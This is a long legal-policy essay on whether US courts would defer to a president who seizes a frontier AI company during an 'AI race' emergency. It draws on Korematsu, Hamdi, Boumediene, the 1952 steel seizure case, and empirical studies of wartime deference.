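# Would courts defer to the president in an AI race as they do in war?

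## What an AI race emergency is, and what deference means

Suppose a US president announces that China is months away from a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, declares a national emergency, and orders the Department of War to take control of an American company that builds the most capable AI models. The order covers the company's data centers, research plans and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. There has been no fighting between the two countries. The company sues the next morning and asks a federal judge to block the order.

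An AI race emergency is a claim of emergency power based on a rival's progress in AI capability, without any attack or armed conflict. A wartime crisis is a period in which US forces are in open hostilities, whether or not Congress has declared war. American courts have often deferred to presidents during wars, but because of this difference, it is unsettled whether they would do the same in an AI race emergency. A court defers when it accepts the executive's view on a question it could have decided for itself, so a judge who studies the evidence and agrees with the president has not deferred to him.

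### Where US policy stood in late 2026

In August 2023 President Joe Biden declared a national emergency that partly fits this description. Executive Order 14105 declared the emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and named China in its annex. Biden used the emergency to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. The order did not give officials control over American developers, and as of late November 2026 no later declaration appears to have done so.

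An AI race emergency would be easy to declare. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and renew it every year, and the declaration activates powers that Congress has written into other laws. The first entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* is Jimmy Carter's declaration over Iran in November 1979, which Donald Trump renewed in November 2025. From Reagan to Biden, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term. Trump had far exceeded that rate by August 2025, when The Spokesman-Review reported that experts thought some of his declarations covered no true emergency.

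On AI, though, the Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary agreements to orders. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show the government new models before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump has ordered the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence"). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord does not call for legislation now and allows only that a law may make sense "over time".

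On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter reportedly raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Such a duty would fall far short of government control. The Justice Department, whose lawyers would have to defend a takeover order in court, has its own task force under an October 13 memorandum. The memorandum, quoted in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, refers to American leadership in AI being "safeguarded against compromise".

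Relations with China have meanwhile warmed a little. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in an American lead had given him more room to talk (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

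A company fighting a takeover order would cite all this against the government. Trump called the US the world leader in AI, and he left safety to voluntary promises. If he then claimed that the country was about to lose the AI race, a judge would want to know what had changed. The government could answer that one successful training run in China had changed the situation, and that might be true.

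Other episodes suggest a rougher approach. In June the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. The Cairo Review says officials offered no evidence or specifics, while Anthropic maintained that the issue was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. In November, defense officials considered using the Defense Production Act to make the chip maker Nvidia take back its departed chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. The 1950 law lets a president require companies to put defense orders first. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production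 Act*.

The Cairo Review expects private companies to come gradually under heavy state supervision, and judges that the US is not close to formal nationalization. But it lists a Chinese breakthrough among the shocks that could speed things up.

### Five things a court can defer on

The judge in the takeover case would have at least five separate decisions to make, and could defer to the president on some of them and not on others.

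1. The facts of the threat. The government says that a Chinese laboratory will have a decisive model by spring. A deferential judge accepts the date without asking how the analysts arrived at it.
2. The reading of the statute. The president relies on a law about allocating materials and says that model weights are materials. A deferential judge accepts that reading if it is plausible, even if another reading is better.
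3. The choice of means. The threat is real and the law applies, but the company offers to let government inspectors into its offices, and the president wants to run the company. A deferential judge does not ask whether inspectors would have been enough.
4. Interim relief, meaning a temporary order that decides what happens while the case is pending. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and Navy sonar, the Supreme Court lifted limits on training exercises off California, largely because senior officers had said that the limits would harm readiness.
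5. Whether to hear the case at all. A judge may decide that the question of who is winning the AI race belongs to the elected branches, or that a trial would expose state secrets. The company then loses without any ruling on whether the president had the power.

The split matters because a president can win on one point and lose the case on another. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman without finding that he had exaggerated the country's need for steel.

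Deference on the meaning of statutes has also become harder to get. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop accepting an agency's reading of an unclear law merely because it is reasonable. That ruling concerned agencies, so a president who acts personally under an emergency law could argue that it does not bind him in the same way. Still, a government lawyer in 2026 would probably rather argue about the facts of the threat, where judges feel least confident, or about interim relief, where a judge can defer without setting a lasting rule.

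### Jackson's three categories

A court first has to ask where the president's power comes from. Judges usually start with a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in the steel case, and that the Supreme Court has since adopted. It ranks presidential acts by how they relate to what Congress has done.

A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, because he has his own constitutional powers plus any that Congress can give him. When Congress has said nothing, he has only his own powers and acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where he and Congress may share authority or it may be unclear who holds it. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb." He then has his own powers minus any that Congress may lawfully restrict, and a court can uphold his action only by finding that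 Congress had no power to prevent it.

The takeover order could fall into any of the three categories. The president is in the strongest position if a statute covers it, such as the Defense Production Act or IEEPA (the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions in a declared emergency). If no statute covers it and Congress has never considered the matter, he is in the zone of twilight. The company would argue that he is in the weakest position because Congress has written detailed emergency laws, none of them mentions running an AI company, and Congress left that power out on purpose.

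Much of the dispute would therefore be about which category applies, since a lawyer can present the same silence from Congress as room to act or as a refusal. Bills now before Congress could change the answer. The FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as pending, would require risk management and independent evaluation of developers. If Congress passed it, choosing supervision over control, a later presidential takeover order would look more like defiance of Congress. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn could have the opposite effect. According to The Cairo Review, it mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

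Jackson also thought that disputes in the zone of twilight would depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory. An emergency claim therefore fits best in this middle category, where a frightening intelligence report can most strengthen the president's legal case and where it matters most whether the judge examines the basis for the report.

### How an AI race differs from a war

The wartime cases are the main evidence of how judges behave under pressure, but they arose under different conditions from those of an AI race. Five differences matter most, and each could make a court more or less deferential.

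The most obvious difference between an AI race and a war is the absence of open hostilities. In a war, casualties make the emergency visible to a judge, and Congress has often voted for the fighting or at least funded it. A race offers no such public evidence and does not end with an armistice, so a judge may suspect that a temporary power will become permanent, as the 47-year-old Iran emergency illustrates. On the other hand, a judge might reason that the point of winning the race is to keep a hostile power from gaining a lead it could use, and that an order delayed until hostilities began would be useless. Emergency statutes also do not generally require a war.

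The plaintiffs would also differ. The best-known wartime plaintiffs were individuals whom the government had locked up or restricted. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general models, would come to court with money, excellent lawyers, and arguments about property and statutory limits that American judges know well. These advantages should reduce deference. But money can compensate a company for lost property in a way that it cannot compensate a prisoner for lost years, so a judge may feel less urgency. Companies can also decline to sue. Developers need the government's help with chips, power and permits, as The Cairo Review observes, and one that depends on federal goodwill may settle quietly. Anthropic sued the Department of War in 2026, however, so the incentive to settle does not always keep developers out of court.

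Judges know little about how to measure an AI model's capabilities, and Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, says that courts have no framework for judging algorithmic military decisions. This normally favors the government, since a judge who cannot assess a general's opinion tends to accept it. In an AI case, however, the plaintiff has much of the expertise, because it built the model and employs people who can say what a rival would need to match it. In the Fable 5 episode, public reporting suggests that US officials learned of the problem from Amazon's cloud business. A judge may see less reason to trust the government's technical judgment when the government had to get it from industry.

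Secrecy more clearly hurts the company. The government's case would rest on intelligence about unreleased Chinese models, which the judge would receive as classified evidence that the company might never see in full. The company cannot rebut a capability test without knowing what the test was. A judge might demand more from the government because nobody in the courtroom can challenge its evidence. Public evidence could also help the company, since anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release openly, but it would help little if the government's claim concerned an unreleased model.

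Finally, events in AI may move faster than a lawsuit. If the president says the country has six months, a case that takes two years will end too late to constrain the president, so the ruling on interim relief becomes the only one that counts. A judge who fears that an injunction would lose the race for everyone will hesitate to issue one. But the company can also point to irreversible harm, because once officials have copied the model weights, no later judgment can make them forget what they learned. Six months is also long enough to ask Congress for a law, and for the courts to rule if they hurry. The Supreme Court decided the steel case less than two months after the seizure.

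### Three predictions

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, expects courts to defer. In an October 2025 speech, he argued that they would accept broad presidential action in an AI crisis, as they usually have in crises from the Civil War to the years after 9/11. He cites the *Prize Cases*, which upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, *Korematsu*, on the exclusion of Japanese Americans, and *Trump v. Hawaii*, on the first Trump administration's travel bans. He treats the steel case and the detention cases *Hamdi* and *Boumediene* as exceptions. He adds that presidents act before Congress can react, and that classification hides the details from everyone else.

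Rozenshtein's account only partly fits the race, because the emergencies he describes at length are attacks: a foreign power uses AI against the electrical grid or the banks, and within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his own constitutional authority. A judge would find that much closer to Pearl Harbor than to a report about someone else's research progress. Rozenshtein does warn that the AI arms race could become a "permanent emergency". And *Trump v. Hawaii* shows that the Supreme Court can defer on national security without an attack under way, though that case concerned the entry of foreigners, where Congress has given presidents unusually broad powers. Rozenshtein also cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of presidential reach, but he was writing before the Supreme Court had ruled on them.

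*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 article in The New Republic, makes the bolder claim that the president already has inherent emergency power over AI companies. It argues that the steel case was different because the steel industry was only making steel, whereas AI companies are developing something that could threaten the existence of the state. It proposes a fairly mild remedy, in which the president would put government-paid, nonvoting directors on company boards and give them the right to see every internal document on AI development. The order would lapse after a year unless renewed. The companies would stay privately owned, and Congress could override the arrangement.

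This argument concerns a danger that comes from the company's own product. The article describes a private firm that builds a "godlike" AI able to wage war, and it finds some reassurance in the idea that China's rulers would control their own systems. In an AI race emergency, the president wants the company because the country needs what it makes, which is almost exactly what Truman said about steel. The article's central distinction therefore does little to support a takeover based on a Chinese lead. The article also seems to leave open the possibility that the president would lose in court, since it ends by suggesting that in a true emergency a president could ignore an adverse ruling, as Lincoln did in 1861.

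The contrary view is that a race without fighting looks to a judge like ordinary economic policy. Governments routinely compete over technology with subsidies, export controls and investments. Washington now owns stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes those stakes as bids for control. The Defense Production Act began as a law for wartime mobilization and has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defense, according to Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*. Grabow objects to this as policy, but a judge who agreed would have reason to be wary of another order that invokes "defense" to intervene in an industry. That judge would probably apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive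 claims a power of great economic or political weight.

This view has its own weakness, because frontier AI is already more than an industry. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If a model is part of an intelligence operation, a judge will find it hard to treat its maker as an ordinary manufacturer. The government could also keep the weights for months, even if it eventually lost the argument about economic policy, if the courts left the order in effect while they considered the case.

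## Internment and detention: individuals against the government in wartime

Rozenshtein cites *Korematsu* as an example of deference and counts *Hamdi* and *Boumediene* as exceptions. In all three cases, the government took away someone's physical freedom during a war and told judges to trust the military about the reasons. Fred Korematsu lost, while Yaser Hamdi and Lakhdar Boumediene won, although the justices conceded more to the government in those two cases than the outcomes suggest.

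### Korematsu

On February 19, 1942, about ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt signed an executive order that let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they chose. A month later Congress made it a crime to disobey those commanders. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, imposed a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry, including American citizens, then ordered them out district by district. His order of May 3 covered the county where Korematsu, an American-born welder, lived. Korematsu stayed, and police arrested him on May 30. A federal court convicted him and put him on probation, but the Army took him into custody.

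In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the conviction. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that courts must examine racial restrictions with "the most rigid scrutiny," but he did not do so himself. The Army had concluded that some Japanese Americans were disloyal, that nobody could quickly tell which ones, and that a curfew gave too little protection. Black wrote that the justices could not "reject as unfounded" this judgment, though no court had taken evidence on it. He deferred to the Army on both the facts of the threat and the choice of means. He also stressed that Congress had backed the Army by statute, which puts the president in the strongest category of Jackson's later scheme.

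Black also left the question of detention for another case. Korematsu's lawyers argued that the exclusion order made no sense apart from the detention that followed it, but Black answered that the trial court had convicted Korematsu only of staying in the area. Justice Owen Roberts pointed out in dissent that DeWitt's order of March 27 forbade Korematsu to leave the military zone, while the order of May 3 forbade him to stay in it. He could obey both only by reporting to an "assembly center", which Roberts called a euphemism for a prison.

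On the same day, the justices ruled for Mitsuye Endo, holding that officials had no authority to keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty they conceded. By then the ruling required little change in government policy, because the Army had announced the end of the mass exclusion the day before.

Justice Frank Murphy's dissent is the most useful of the three for a judge who must assess an emergency without expertise. Murphy accepted that judges owe military officers great respect and that the fear of invasion in early 1942 was real. But DeWitt's reasons were mostly claims about race, religion and culture, on which a general has no special knowledge, so Murphy thought they deserved none of the weight that judges give to military opinion. DeWitt's report even treated the absence of sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. Murphy also checked the claim of urgency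 against the dates. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the Army removed the last person. Britain had set up 112 tribunals that examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months, but the Army said it had no time to do the same for 112,000 people, many of them children or elderly.

A judge could apply all of this to a takeover order without understanding how companies train models. An intelligence officer may well know what a Chinese laboratory has built, but he is guessing about business if he adds that an American company would move faster under federal management. If the president says there are six months left, a judge can ask what officials did in the two months before the order. She should also be wary of the argument that the absence of public evidence of a Chinese breakthrough proves how well China has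 hidden it.

Justice Jackson's dissent in Korematsu would help a plaintiff less than its reputation suggests. Jackson thought that courts could never properly assess military necessity, because the evidence would be secret or inadmissible, and the justices had only General DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". He would have let the Army carry out its order but refused to convict anyone for disobeying it. He thought a judicial opinion approving the order would be worse than the order itself, because the principle would remain available "like a loaded weapon" to any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. His approach protects a defendant whom the government wants to punish, but it does much less for a company that needs a court order to get its data centers back.

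Jackson added that if Congress passed such a law in peacetime, he supposed the Court would refuse to enforce it. A company could quote that line and a footnote by Roberts, who wrote that no commander's statement can stop a court from asking whether an emergency ever existed and whether it still does. Roberts cited *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), in which the justices let a Washington landlord argue that the wartime housing emergency behind the city's rent controls had ended. *Chastleton* fits an AI developer better than *Korematsu* does because it Involved a property owner.

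### The evidence the government withheld

The justices who accepted DeWitt's account did not know what other officials thought of it. In January 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had investigated Japanese Americans in Los Angeles, estimated that fewer than 3 percent might act as saboteurs or agents, and that the authorities already knew the most dangerous. He recommended judging people individually. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated DeWitt's stories of illegal radio transmissions and signals to enemy ships, and neither could substantiate them. Two Justice Department lawyers on the case, Edward Ennis and John Burling, tried to warn the Court in a footnote to the government's brief. After the War Department objected, their superiors made the footnote too vague to alert the justices.

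The War Department had also rewritten DeWitt's report. In the original, DeWitt said that nobody could reliably establish the loyalty of Japanese Americans however long the Army took, so time was not the problem. Officials changed the passage to say that there had been too little time, and tried to destroy the original copies. Black's opinion for the Court later gave the same reason, that "time was short."

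Peter Irons, a legal historian, found the Justice Department's memos in the early 1980s, and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had spent part of the war in the camps, found a surviving copy of the original report. Korematsu used these documents to seek a writ of *coram nobis*, which lets a court correct a fundamental error in a conviction after the sentence has ended. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel threw out the conviction in November 1983 and published her opinion in 1984. Appeals judges later cleared Gordon Hirabayashi, who had lost the earlier curfew case. Congress apologized in 1988 and paid reparations. But because Patel was a trial judge, she could correct the facts but not overturn the Supreme Court's legal ruling.

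All this took about 40 years. Companies could challenge the public part of the government's case more effectively than Korematsu could, but they would have the same trouble learning that some of the government's own analysts disagreed. A judge with access to the classified record could ask specifically for the dissenting assessments, since government lawyers might not volunteer them.

### What *Trump v. Hawaii* repudiated

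The Supreme Court disowned *Korematsu* in June 2018 in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the same decision that upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them largely Muslim. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the five-justice majority that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, borrowing from Jackson's dissent, that it "has no place in law under the Constitution".

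The opinion is very deferential. Trump relied on a statute that lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners when he finds that their entry would harm the country, and Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The challengers pointed to Trump's statements about Muslims and argued that the government's worldwide security review was a pretext. The majority considered the statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible security purpose, and declined to examine how persuasive the president's reasons were. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the government had kept the review's report secret and compared the majority's reasoning to *Korematsu*. The justices had also let the restrictions take full effect in December 2017, more than six months before they ruled on them.

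In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Court condemned the internment of citizens because of their race, but it also accepted a security judgment without looking closely at the basis for it. It rejected the result in *Korematsu*, but perhaps not much of the method. A government lawyer defending a takeover order would cite *Trump v. Hawaii* as support for deferring to the president's security judgment. The company's best reply would be that Chief Justice Roberts based much of his deference on the wording of the immigration law, and that the president would need a similarly broad law about AI companies, or at least about companies.

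### Hamdi and Boumediene

A week after September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks and those who harbored them. Hamdi and Boumediene spent years in custody under that authorization.

Hamdi was born in Louisiana and grew up in Saudi Arabia. Afghan allies of the United States captured him in Afghanistan in late 2001 and handed him over to American forces. When officials discovered that he was a U.S. citizen, they moved him from Guantanamo Bay to a Navy prison in Virginia, but they filed no charges. His father asked a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a prisoner's detention to a judge. The government's evidence was a nine-paragraph statement by a Defense Department adviser, Michael Mobbs, who had read the records but seen none of the events. According to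 Mobbs, Hamdi had joined a Taliban unit and surrendered with a rifle. The government argued, and an appeals court agreed, that a court should ask only whether this account, taken as true, would justify detention.

In June 2004, five Supreme Court justices agreed that the authorization to use force allowed the government to detain enemy fighters, because armies have always held captured fighters until the fighting ends. But eight of the nine rejected the claim that the government could keep a citizen in prison on Mobbs's word alone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for herself and three others, said that a state of war "is not a blank check" and that the government must tell Hamdi the factual basis for his detention and give him a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. She would still have let the hearing favor the government by allowing hearsay and a presumption that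 the government's evidence was correct, and she thought a military tribunal might be good enough.

Boumediene was an Algerian-born Bosnian citizen whom Bosnian police arrested in October 2001, at American urging, over an alleged plot to bomb the US embassy in Sarajevo. Bosnia's supreme court ordered his release in January 2002 for lack of evidence, but the Bosnian authorities handed him to American forces, who flew him to Guantanamo. The US government claimed that foreigners held there, outside US territory, had no constitutional right to habeas corpus. Congress agreed with the president and passed laws in 2005 and 2006 that barred courts from hearing habeas petitions from Guantanamo and replaced them with a limited review of military tribunals' findings.

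In June 2008, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on habeas petitions by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Constitution's protection of habeas corpus reached Guantanamo, where the United States had complete practical control, and that the substitute for habeas was inadequate, partly because a detainee could not offer the reviewing court new evidence of his innocence. The majority insisted that a judge must be able to decide whether a particular prisoner was an enemy fighter, but did not question the war or the power to detain enemy fighters.

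That decision gave Boumediene a hearing in November 2008. By then the government had dropped its allegation about the embassy plot and accused him of planning to travel to Afghanistan to fight. Judge Richard Leon, a Bush appointee, found that this accusation rested on a classified document from a single unnamed source whose reliability he could not test, and he ordered Boumediene's release. Other detainees fared worse. In *Latif* (2011) an appeals court told trial judges to presume that an intelligence report accurately recorded what its source had said, which restored much of the courts' deference to the government on the evidence that was hardest to check. Hamdi never had his hearing. The government sent him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004 under a deal in which he gave up his citizenship.

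Korematsu and Hamdi each waited about two and a half years after arrest or capture for a Supreme Court ruling, and Boumediene waited almost six and a half years after arriving at Guantanamo. The Court can rule much faster. In *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), it ruled on the military trial of eight German saboteurs within a day of hearing the arguments, but in that case the government wanted a quick decision, and it executed six of the men the following week.

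### Does war move the Court?

Korematsu, Hamdi and Boumediene are famous, but three cases can be read to support almost any rule. For *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) collected a larger sample of 3,344 cases from the 1941 to 2001 terms in which someone claimed a violation of rights or liberties, and tested whether claimants did worse when the country was at war. They classed a case as wartime if the justices heard it during the Second World War, the Korean War, the Vietnam War, the Gulf War or the first months of the war in Afghanistan.

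Comparing winning rates in wartime and peacetime would be misleading, because liberal justices happened to dominate the Court in most of the war years. The study therefore paired wartime cases with similar peacetime cases, matching them on the politics of the middle justice, the lower court's ruling, the term, and whether the decision made the front page of the *New York Times*. It attributed any remaining difference within the pairs to war.

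Epstein and colleagues found that during wartime, the claimant's chance of winning fell by about 10 percentage points in cases unrelated to the war. The drop was 13 points in free speech and other First Amendment cases and 8 in criminal procedure. They found no measurable effect in the 134 cases that grew out of a war, such as disputes over the draft, internment and military seizures of property.

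This is nearly the opposite of the common assumption. To explain it, the researchers suggest that in war cases the justices stop balancing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorized what the president did. *Korematsu* and *Endo* fit this theory. The government won in *Korematsu*, where a statute backed the exclusion order, and lost in *Endo*, where nothing clearly authorized the detention of loyal citizens. *Hamdi* fits as well. *Boumediene*, which came after the study, fits badly, because the president lost even though Congress had sided with him. The researchers admit that they built the theory from the same data, so they cannot use those data to test it.

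If the researchers are right, a president cannot expect to win a takeover case merely by calling the situation a war, and the company's lawyers should spend most of their time on the statutes. But the finding about war cases is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that they would have detected a large effect, yet their matched estimates are near zero with a standard error of 12 or 13 points, which leaves room for a fall of 20 points or a rise of 20. War could have hurt claimants twice as much in war cases as in ordinary ones, and the researchers could have missed it.

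The comparison also shows only whether the justices deferred more in war cases heard during the fighting than in war cases heard afterwards, while a company would want to know how much they deferred overall. If they deferred heavily and equally in both periods, the comparison would show no difference. Counting wins and losses can also hide deference, since *Hamdi* counts as a win for the prisoner even though most of the justices accepted the power to detain him.

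The result may also depend on which cases reach the Court, since people who expect to lose in wartime may not sue and the justices choose most of the cases they hear. In search-and-seizure cases, the facts were about as extreme in war as in peace, but there were too few war-related cases to run the same check on them. The sample also covers only five wars, and the effect was consistent in the Second World War but slight in Vietnam. Studying a different set of cases gives a different result. Among cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party and its top courtroom lawyer appeared, the justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars.

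Epstein and colleagues briefly report a result that is perhaps the most relevant to an AI race emergency. They also tested "rally" periods, when an international event raised the president's approval rating by 10 points or more, and found little effect on the justices, so public alarm did not seem to be enough to sway them. They left the Cold War out of their list of wars, so the long technological rivalry that most resembles the AI race is mostly in their peacetime sample.

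Even when alarm does affect the justices, the effect may fade quickly. In a doctoral thesis on the 1994 to 2004 terms, Levey (2013) found that the justices turned more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after September 11, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. They decided *Hamdi* in the 2003 term.

### A prisoner's claim and a company's claim

A prisoner's largest advantage in court is habeas corpus. The Constitution protects it by name and allows its suspension only in cases of rebellion or invasion, which is why Boumediene could win against the president and Congress together. It also requires the government to justify the detention. Even the Venezuelans whom the government tried to deport in 2025 under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, could use it. A company has no equivalent, so it must find another legal route into court. If it wants an injunction, it must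 also show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest is on its side. The public interest would be hard to prove if China were believed to be months from a decisive lead.

Bodily freedom also counts for more than property. O'Connor weighed Hamdi's interest in being free, which was very strong, against the burden a hearing would place on the military. The Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. So if Congress clearly authorized a takeover, the company might be entitled to a very large payment and little else, unless it could persuade a judge that copying its weights caused irreparable harm.

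Still, judges may also defer less on property. Epstein and colleagues found no wartime drop in ordinary due process cases, which include claims over seized property. This is a hint at most, because they matched only 68 such cases and the category also includes prisoners' rights. They also raise the possibility that judges more readily uphold measures aimed at an identifiable group of outsiders, as much of the public saw Japanese Americans in 1942. A large American company with shareholders and allies in Congress is hard to treat as an outsider.

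The company could also afford its own lawyers, so it would avoid much of the delay the prisoners faced. Hamdi first met a lawyer about two years after his capture, and his father had to start the case for him. Korematsu depended on civil liberties lawyers, and Boumediene on a law firm that worked for free. A frontier AI developer could file within a day, as the steel companies did in 1952.

Suing quickly has a disadvantage, though. Hamdi and Boumediene reached the Supreme Court years after September 11, when the justices could consider the government's claims more calmly. A company that sues the next morning gets its ruling on interim relief when judges know least about the threat and fear it most. If it waits until judges are calmer, the government will already have the model weights.

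## The steel mill seizure of 1952

When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the steel companies sued at once and won. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that he had no power to take the mills, although American troops were fighting in Korea and the government said they needed the steel. The case is probably the best precedent an AI developer has, because the plaintiffs were large companies whose product the president called vital to national defense. But the government held the mills for the 55 days between the seizure and the ruling. That would be a much bigger problem for an AI developer, because its main asset is a file that officials can copy.

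### How the case went

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union asked for a raise of 35 cents an hour. Its members had not had a raise since 1950, while the companies had made very large profits from the Korean War. Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, which proposed 26 cents the following March. The union was willing to accept, but the companies refused unless the government, which controlled prices during the war, let them charge $12 more per ton. On the evening of April 8, with a strike due just after midnight, Truman announced that he was seizing 88 mills.

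The takeover was mild at first. According to Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the company presidents stayed on as "operating managers", the government kept a separate set of books, and the mills had to fly the American flag.

Within an hour of the speech, lawyers for two of the companies brought a written motion to a federal judge's house, but he would not act without hearing the government. The next day Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused a temporary restraining order because he was reluctant to nullify a president's act and thought the threat of immediate harm too remote. The case then went to Judge David Pine. Holmes Baldridge of the Justice Department told Pine that courts could not restrain the president, and that only elections and impeachment limited his power. When Pine suggested that this was an argument from expediency, Baldridge horrified his colleagues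 in the administration by answering that it was "expediency backed by power".

Pine ruled for the companies on April 29 and signed the injunction on April 30. The court of appeals suspended it the same day by five votes to four. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, left the injunction suspended, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled on June 2.

When the justices took the case, their one condition was that the government could not agree to a wage increase in the meantime. Union and company leaders were at the White House that day and had just reached an agreement in principle. When the news arrived, the companies stopped making concessions, presumably because Truman's main threat had been to raise wages himself while he held the mills.

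### An emergency that nobody disputed

The government backed its claim with sworn statements from the officials in charge of defense, atomic energy, transport and industrial production. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, swore that a stoppage would immediately and seriously cut weapons production. Military goods used 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition used 35 percent of the output of another type of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Other officials swore that the country had no appreciable steel reserves.

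The companies did not contradict any of this. Their lawyer, John W. Davis, argued that the effects of a strike would pass, but that giving a president such power would have lasting effects.

The majority did not test the forecast either. Justice Hugo Black, who had taken the Army's word in *Korematsu* eight years earlier, stated what Truman believed about steel, then asked whether he had the authority to act on it. Justice William Douglas wrote that the emergency undoubtedly "bore heavily on the country" but did not create any power. An AI developer that made the same argument would not have to prove that China was behind. It could leave the president's intelligence report unchallenged and contest only his legal authority, avoiding a dispute over evidence it might not be allowed to see.

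### What the justices made of Congress and the war

Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power has to come from a statute or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act too cumbersome for the crisis. When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on strikes in 1947, it had rejected an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants in emergencies. For constitutional authority, the government cited cases about the powers of commanders in a theater of war. Black replied that even an expanding idea of that theater did not cover labor disputes at home, and he said little more about Korea.

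Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black but relied much more on the history. He counted at least 16 laws since 1916 in which Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits on time, purpose or procedure. In 1947 the House had voted down a general seizure power by more than three to one. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had told presidents to ask when they needed the power. The fighting in Korea might have been a good reason for Congress to change its mind, but Congress had not done so. He accepted that a long and unbroken practice by earlier presidents could be evidence of their powers, but he found only three comparable seizures, all between June and December 1941.

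Frankfurter also addressed the government's argument that an injunction would harm the public. He reasoned that presidents presumably claim disputed powers only when a great public interest is at stake, so a judge who stopped at that interest would never decide whether the president had the power. This reasoning would help a company seeking interim relief in an AI race emergency. But he expressly left open the legality of a seizure for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved it, and a careful president could write a takeover order with those limits.

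Justice Robert Jackson put the case in the weakest of his three categories of presidential power, because Congress had laid down three procedures and Truman had used none of them. Two were ways of taking plants or property that the government itself needed, and the third was the Taft-Hartley procedure, which protected the wider economy from strikes without any seizure. Jackson was also the justice most worried by the government's use of the war to justify the seizure. Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, and the government argued that this gave him power to secure steel for them. Jackson thought no doctrine could be "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president gain control of industry at home by sending soldiers abroad. He would give a president the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but none when he turned that power inward over a lawful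 economic dispute. A takeover order in an AI race would fall between the two, because the president would be aiming at China but the order would apply to an American company.

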